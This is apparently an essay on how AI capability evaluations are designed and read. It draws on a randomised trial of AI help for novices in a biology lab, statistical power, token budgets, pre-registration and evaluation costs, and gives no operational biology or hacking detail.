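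The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, at 80% against 62.5% (P = 0.025), but that comparison is weaker because people decided whether to keep coming after they knew their group. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

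Several settings determined how much help people could get.

| Setting | What the AI group had |
|---|---|
| Models | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI; GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days |
| Training | Four hours on using AI models in general, which the internet group also received |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours, with no study at home |
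| Refusals | No safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests |
| Actual use | 23 prompts a day on average; from almost no tokens to 1.4 million per person over the whole trial |

Even the heaviest user used less than a thirtieth of the 50 million tokens AISI allowed for a single run of a cyber task. The doses aren't comparable, because a person typing questions can't use tokens as fast as a model working alone, but the trial was clearly far from testing the models' limits. 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

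Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and took this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. The evidence is weak because people chose their own dose, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with a large benefit.

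Two other studies suggest that the effective dose was low. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on computer-based biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone were often more accurate than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the Active Site transcripts and notebooks in November 2026. One task began with planning that people could do entirely on a computer. The original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had got the first step of the plan right and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 were following a workable plan by their last attempt.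 The success rate at the bench could have been 41% instead of 21%, though 41% is an upper estimate because the people with workable plans may have been the most careful ones. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

### What the null result rules out, and for how long

Hong and colleagues planned their trial to have 90% power to detect a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4%, which nearly triples the odds. The tasks were much harder than expected. At the observed success rate, the trial had about 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds and 36% to detect a doubling.

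Of the nine people who succeeded, four had AI and five did not. That split is 0.16 times as likely if AI triples the odds of success as it is if AI makes no difference, and 0.42 times as likely if AI doubles them. Someone who initially considered a tripling and no effect equally likely should now give the tripling a 14% chance. The same calculation for a doubling against no effect still leaves the doubling at about 30%.

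This explains why people close to the trial describe it so differently. Hong and colleagues write that the low number of successes limits how informative the result is, while METR (2026), whose staff helped to run the trial, calls it very informative because it surprised most of the experts. Forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The result is strong evidence against an effect that large, which would have been close to a tripling of the odds, but it provides little evidence about a modest benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is suitably cautious and calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025.

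The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots greatly improve a novice's chances after four hours of training and over 156 hours of work. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that some available AI system, used well, would do so.

The result also goes out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February. AISI's doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can handle is 4.7 months. Nobody has shown that laboratory advice improves as fast, but if it did, models could handle tasks more than twice as long by the time the paper appeared. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. It accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, which rules out models that anyone can download.

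Medical research has a longer delay. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication. The gap arose mainly because 62% of the trials had tested a discontinued family of models. The slowness of trials does not seem to be the main reason, since among studies of models still under development, the randomised trials were no further behind than other studies, though there were only 22 of them. Half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version, so the exact dose their results apply to is unknown.

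### Six things to write down

A useful pre-registration for an AI evaluation has six entries. The table shows all six for a hypothetical test of whether a new model can carry out expert-level hacking.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Working alone with a command line, the model can't do expert-level hacking |
| Range of budgets | Up to 50 million tokens per run, and up to 200 million if the score is still rising |
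| Stopping rule | Stop after two doublings of the budget in a row with no new success, but never below 20 million tokens |
| Positive control | A model known to solve some of these tasks must solve them again with the same software |
| Smallest difference that matters | A success rate of 5%, at which the company would add safeguards |
| Analysis | 60 tasks with five runs each, and a confidence interval that allows for runs on the same task being alike |

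The stopping rule needs the most care, because a curve can look flat by chance. If each doubling of the budget would let 2% more of the runs succeed, a test with 100 independent runs has a 13% chance of showing no new success over one doubling. A tester who stopped there would wrongly report a plateau. The chance of seeing no new success over two doublings in a row is below 2%.

The number of runs also limits how small a gain an evaluation can rule out. If 300 independent runs produce no new success over a doubling, the true gain is probably below 1 percentage point. But runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, 300 runs provide only as much information as about 100 independent ones, and the gain could be as large as 3 points.

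The lower limit of 20 million tokens guards against a curve that stays flat because every budget is too small. AISI's work on minimum informative budgets could eventually provide this limit.

As with aprepitant, a working positive control does not show that the dose was right. A known model may succeed with 5 million tokens on tasks where the new model needs 50 million because it works differently.

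An expiry date would be a useful seventh entry. The team could state that the result lapses after six months, or when a next-generation model comes out, so that nobody cites it two years later as evidence about AI in general.

### What registered evaluations fixed and changed

Active Site registered its trial before the participants began, and its detailed analysis plan after the start but before anyone could see results by group. Hong and colleagues then made several changes. They replaced the planned statistical test because too few people had succeeded for it to be reliable. After the trial ended, and before they knew who was in which group, they lowered the standard for success on one task to a fifth of the original, to match what their own staff had achieved. This was sensible, because if trained staff can't reach a standard, novices will fail it however good their AI is.

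*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models leave out medical information, departed much further from its plan. The registered plan was to give every answer in the main run a second, structured grading and to exclude pilot data. Only 245 of the 3,600 main-run answers received this grading, and 540 of the 785 scores came from a pilot. A planned check of the grading against physicians' judgements never took place. Because the plan was registered and the paper compares it with what was done for each hypothesis, readers can see what is missing and which results to discount.

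A team can also decide in advance how a deviation from its plan will affect its claims. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four registered studies of the software around a language model. In the fourth, any recorded deviation made every claim "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdict for that study. The rule is severe because it treats trivial and serious deviations alike, but it removes the temptation to decide afterwards that a deviation was trivial. The registration also allowed one change of graphics card and driver before a set point, and the team used it. Listing permitted changes in advance seems better than hoping that nothing will change.

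Other teams have focused on making the record hard to alter. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, exact prompts, pass marks and grading scripts in version control before collecting any data. If the researchers later found a flaw, they kept the original file as the reference for the experiments already run. The owner of a repository can rewrite its history, so version control makes a change visible only if someone outside the team has a copy or an independent time stamp.

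Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited how far academic papers lag behind the best models, even tied what their abstract would say to the possible results. This guards against presenting a null result as a different finding in the abstract. But in their methods section they state only that they registered the plan before posting the manuscript, which is a weaker guarantee than registering it before seeing the data.

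### What existing rules ask for

Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security calls for elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art, keeps the risk of under-elicitation low, and matches what relevant attackers could manage. This standard of effort has no numerical threshold and rises as methods improve, whereas a fixed token budget would soon be out of date. But unless a company writes down beforehand how much effort it would count as enough, it can decide after a clean result that it did enough.

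*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how companies report evaluations when they release a model, starting with chemical and biological threats. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), STREAM's criteria cover six domains and apply to benchmarks but not to trials like Active Site's. Better reports would let readers judge the dose, but a reporting standard can't by itself stop a company from choosing the dose after seeing some results.

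The same guidelines offer 33 recommendations for the trials that STREAM leaves out. They recommend keeping the model version fixed, which makes the claim clearer but less current. Active Site instead gave people new models as they came out, though this probably mattered little because the new models arrived so late.

The guidelines also set a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. This makes false positives rarer, but it also makes null results weaker evidence unless the trial is larger. A trial with Active Site's planned numbers would have had about 55% power at that threshold (two-sided) instead of 90%, and would have needed about twice as many people to reach 90%.

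Kaur gives a formula for the weight of a clean safety test and a 22-field form to complete for each kind of harm. Testers enter the number of independent trials, the number that found harm, how similar the answers were within a family of prompts, the rate at which their method finds harm in a positive control, and the strongest claim the result supports. They must set the smallest effect worth detecting before the test. Kaur separately recommends registering the kinds of harm, the rates to detect, the sampling and the decision rule.

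Most of this takes no extra work, because the testers already have the numbers. Yet in nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful answers and an exact total. The form itself has no field for the token budget, so two teams could complete it almost identically after giving their models 50,000 and 50 million tokens. The positive control would reveal the difference only if it also needed the larger budget, so I would add a separate field for the budget.

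An independent assessment suggests that companies' policies are far less detailed than this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Without defining acceptable risk, a company can't determine what difference its tests need to detect.

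The grades cover what companies promise in writing, and a company may test more carefully than its policy requires. Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, so promising a specific token budget carries a risk that promising "appropriate" testing largely avoids.

### Do fixed plans go stale?

The most serious objection to fixing a plan in advance is that models change too fast. Prompts and tools that suit current models may hold back models released six months later. A team that follows its plan will then fail to elicit their full capabilities and report a null result of little value.

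A team can avoid this by registering a rule for choosing the settings instead of the settings themselves. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) does this for the choice of model, to keep researchers from trying models and prompts until one gives the answer they want. The team developed its protocol on 14 existing models, then registered it in March 2026 for models that did not yet exist. The protocol defined which future models would qualify, such as mid-tier conversational models from four named companies. The main test used Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model to appear, and the team used five later models to check whether the result lasted. Bin Tareaf and colleagues similarly suggest that medical trials should name the newest model available at registration or treat the model as a replaceable part.

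This keeps the model current, but the rest of the protocol still comes from older models. If the claim is that a model can't do something, the search rule also has to cover elicitation. A team might commit to trying the three best published scaffolds, doubling the token budget until the stopping rule applies, and spending up to $20,000 on improving the prompts.

When a team searches for the best settings, the top score is partly luck. If ten setups each solve 10% of tasks on average, and each is tried on 50 tasks, the top score will be about 17%. Researchers can correct for this by using exploratory runs to choose a setup and separate confirmatory runs to test it on new tasks. Luck matters less when the result is null. If the best of ten serious attempts still solves nothing, the search makes the null result more convincing, as long as the team reports how many setups it tried.

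*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with volunteers, raises a different objection to strict tests. It concludes that seeking statistical power makes no sense in such studies, and that they should describe how AI changes what people do. The Active Site trial supports the case for description, because its most useful explanation came from transcripts and notebooks, which showed where the models had gone wrong. But the trial also needed a comparison group and a primary outcome chosen in advance, because descriptions of individual participants could not have shown that AI had probably not tripled their chances of success.

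### What a wide search costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR points out that one leading biology benchmark cost more, at $2.9 million, and that skilled staff are harder to find than money.

Tests without human participants are cheaper, but repeating them quickly becomes expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine benchmarks. Running every test eight times would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, which asks a model to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 to run once. In another project, the choice of setup alone changed the cost of identical tasks by a factor of 33.

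Testers can't always save money by running only the largest budget, because accuracy may fall as the budget grows. In most of the comparisons that Hugging Face cites, a higher reasoning-effort setting lowered accuracy.

Splitting the work into exploratory and confirmatory runs cuts the cost. Suppose a team wants to consider six setups on PaperBench. Running each one eight times on all 20 papers would cost $456,000. If the team instead tries each setup once on four of the papers, then runs the best one eight times on the other 16, the total is about $72,000. With only four papers to judge by, the team may pick the wrong setup. Running the best two on the other 16 papers would reduce that risk and raise the total to about $133,000, still less than a third of the cost of running all six in full.

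Testing a range of token budgets costs less than testing a range of setups, because one long run also shows the results at smaller budgets. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, the 300 runs of the imaginary hacking test would cost about $3,000.

Some popular ways to save money on evaluations don't suit null results. Researchers can shrink a benchmark of simple questions more than a hundredfold and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tasks that take many steps, the best available method achieves only a two- to 3.5-fold reduction, by keeping the tasks that models solve 30% to 70% of the time. Those tasks are good for ranking models, but a team that wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous has to keep the hardest tasks, which that method removes.
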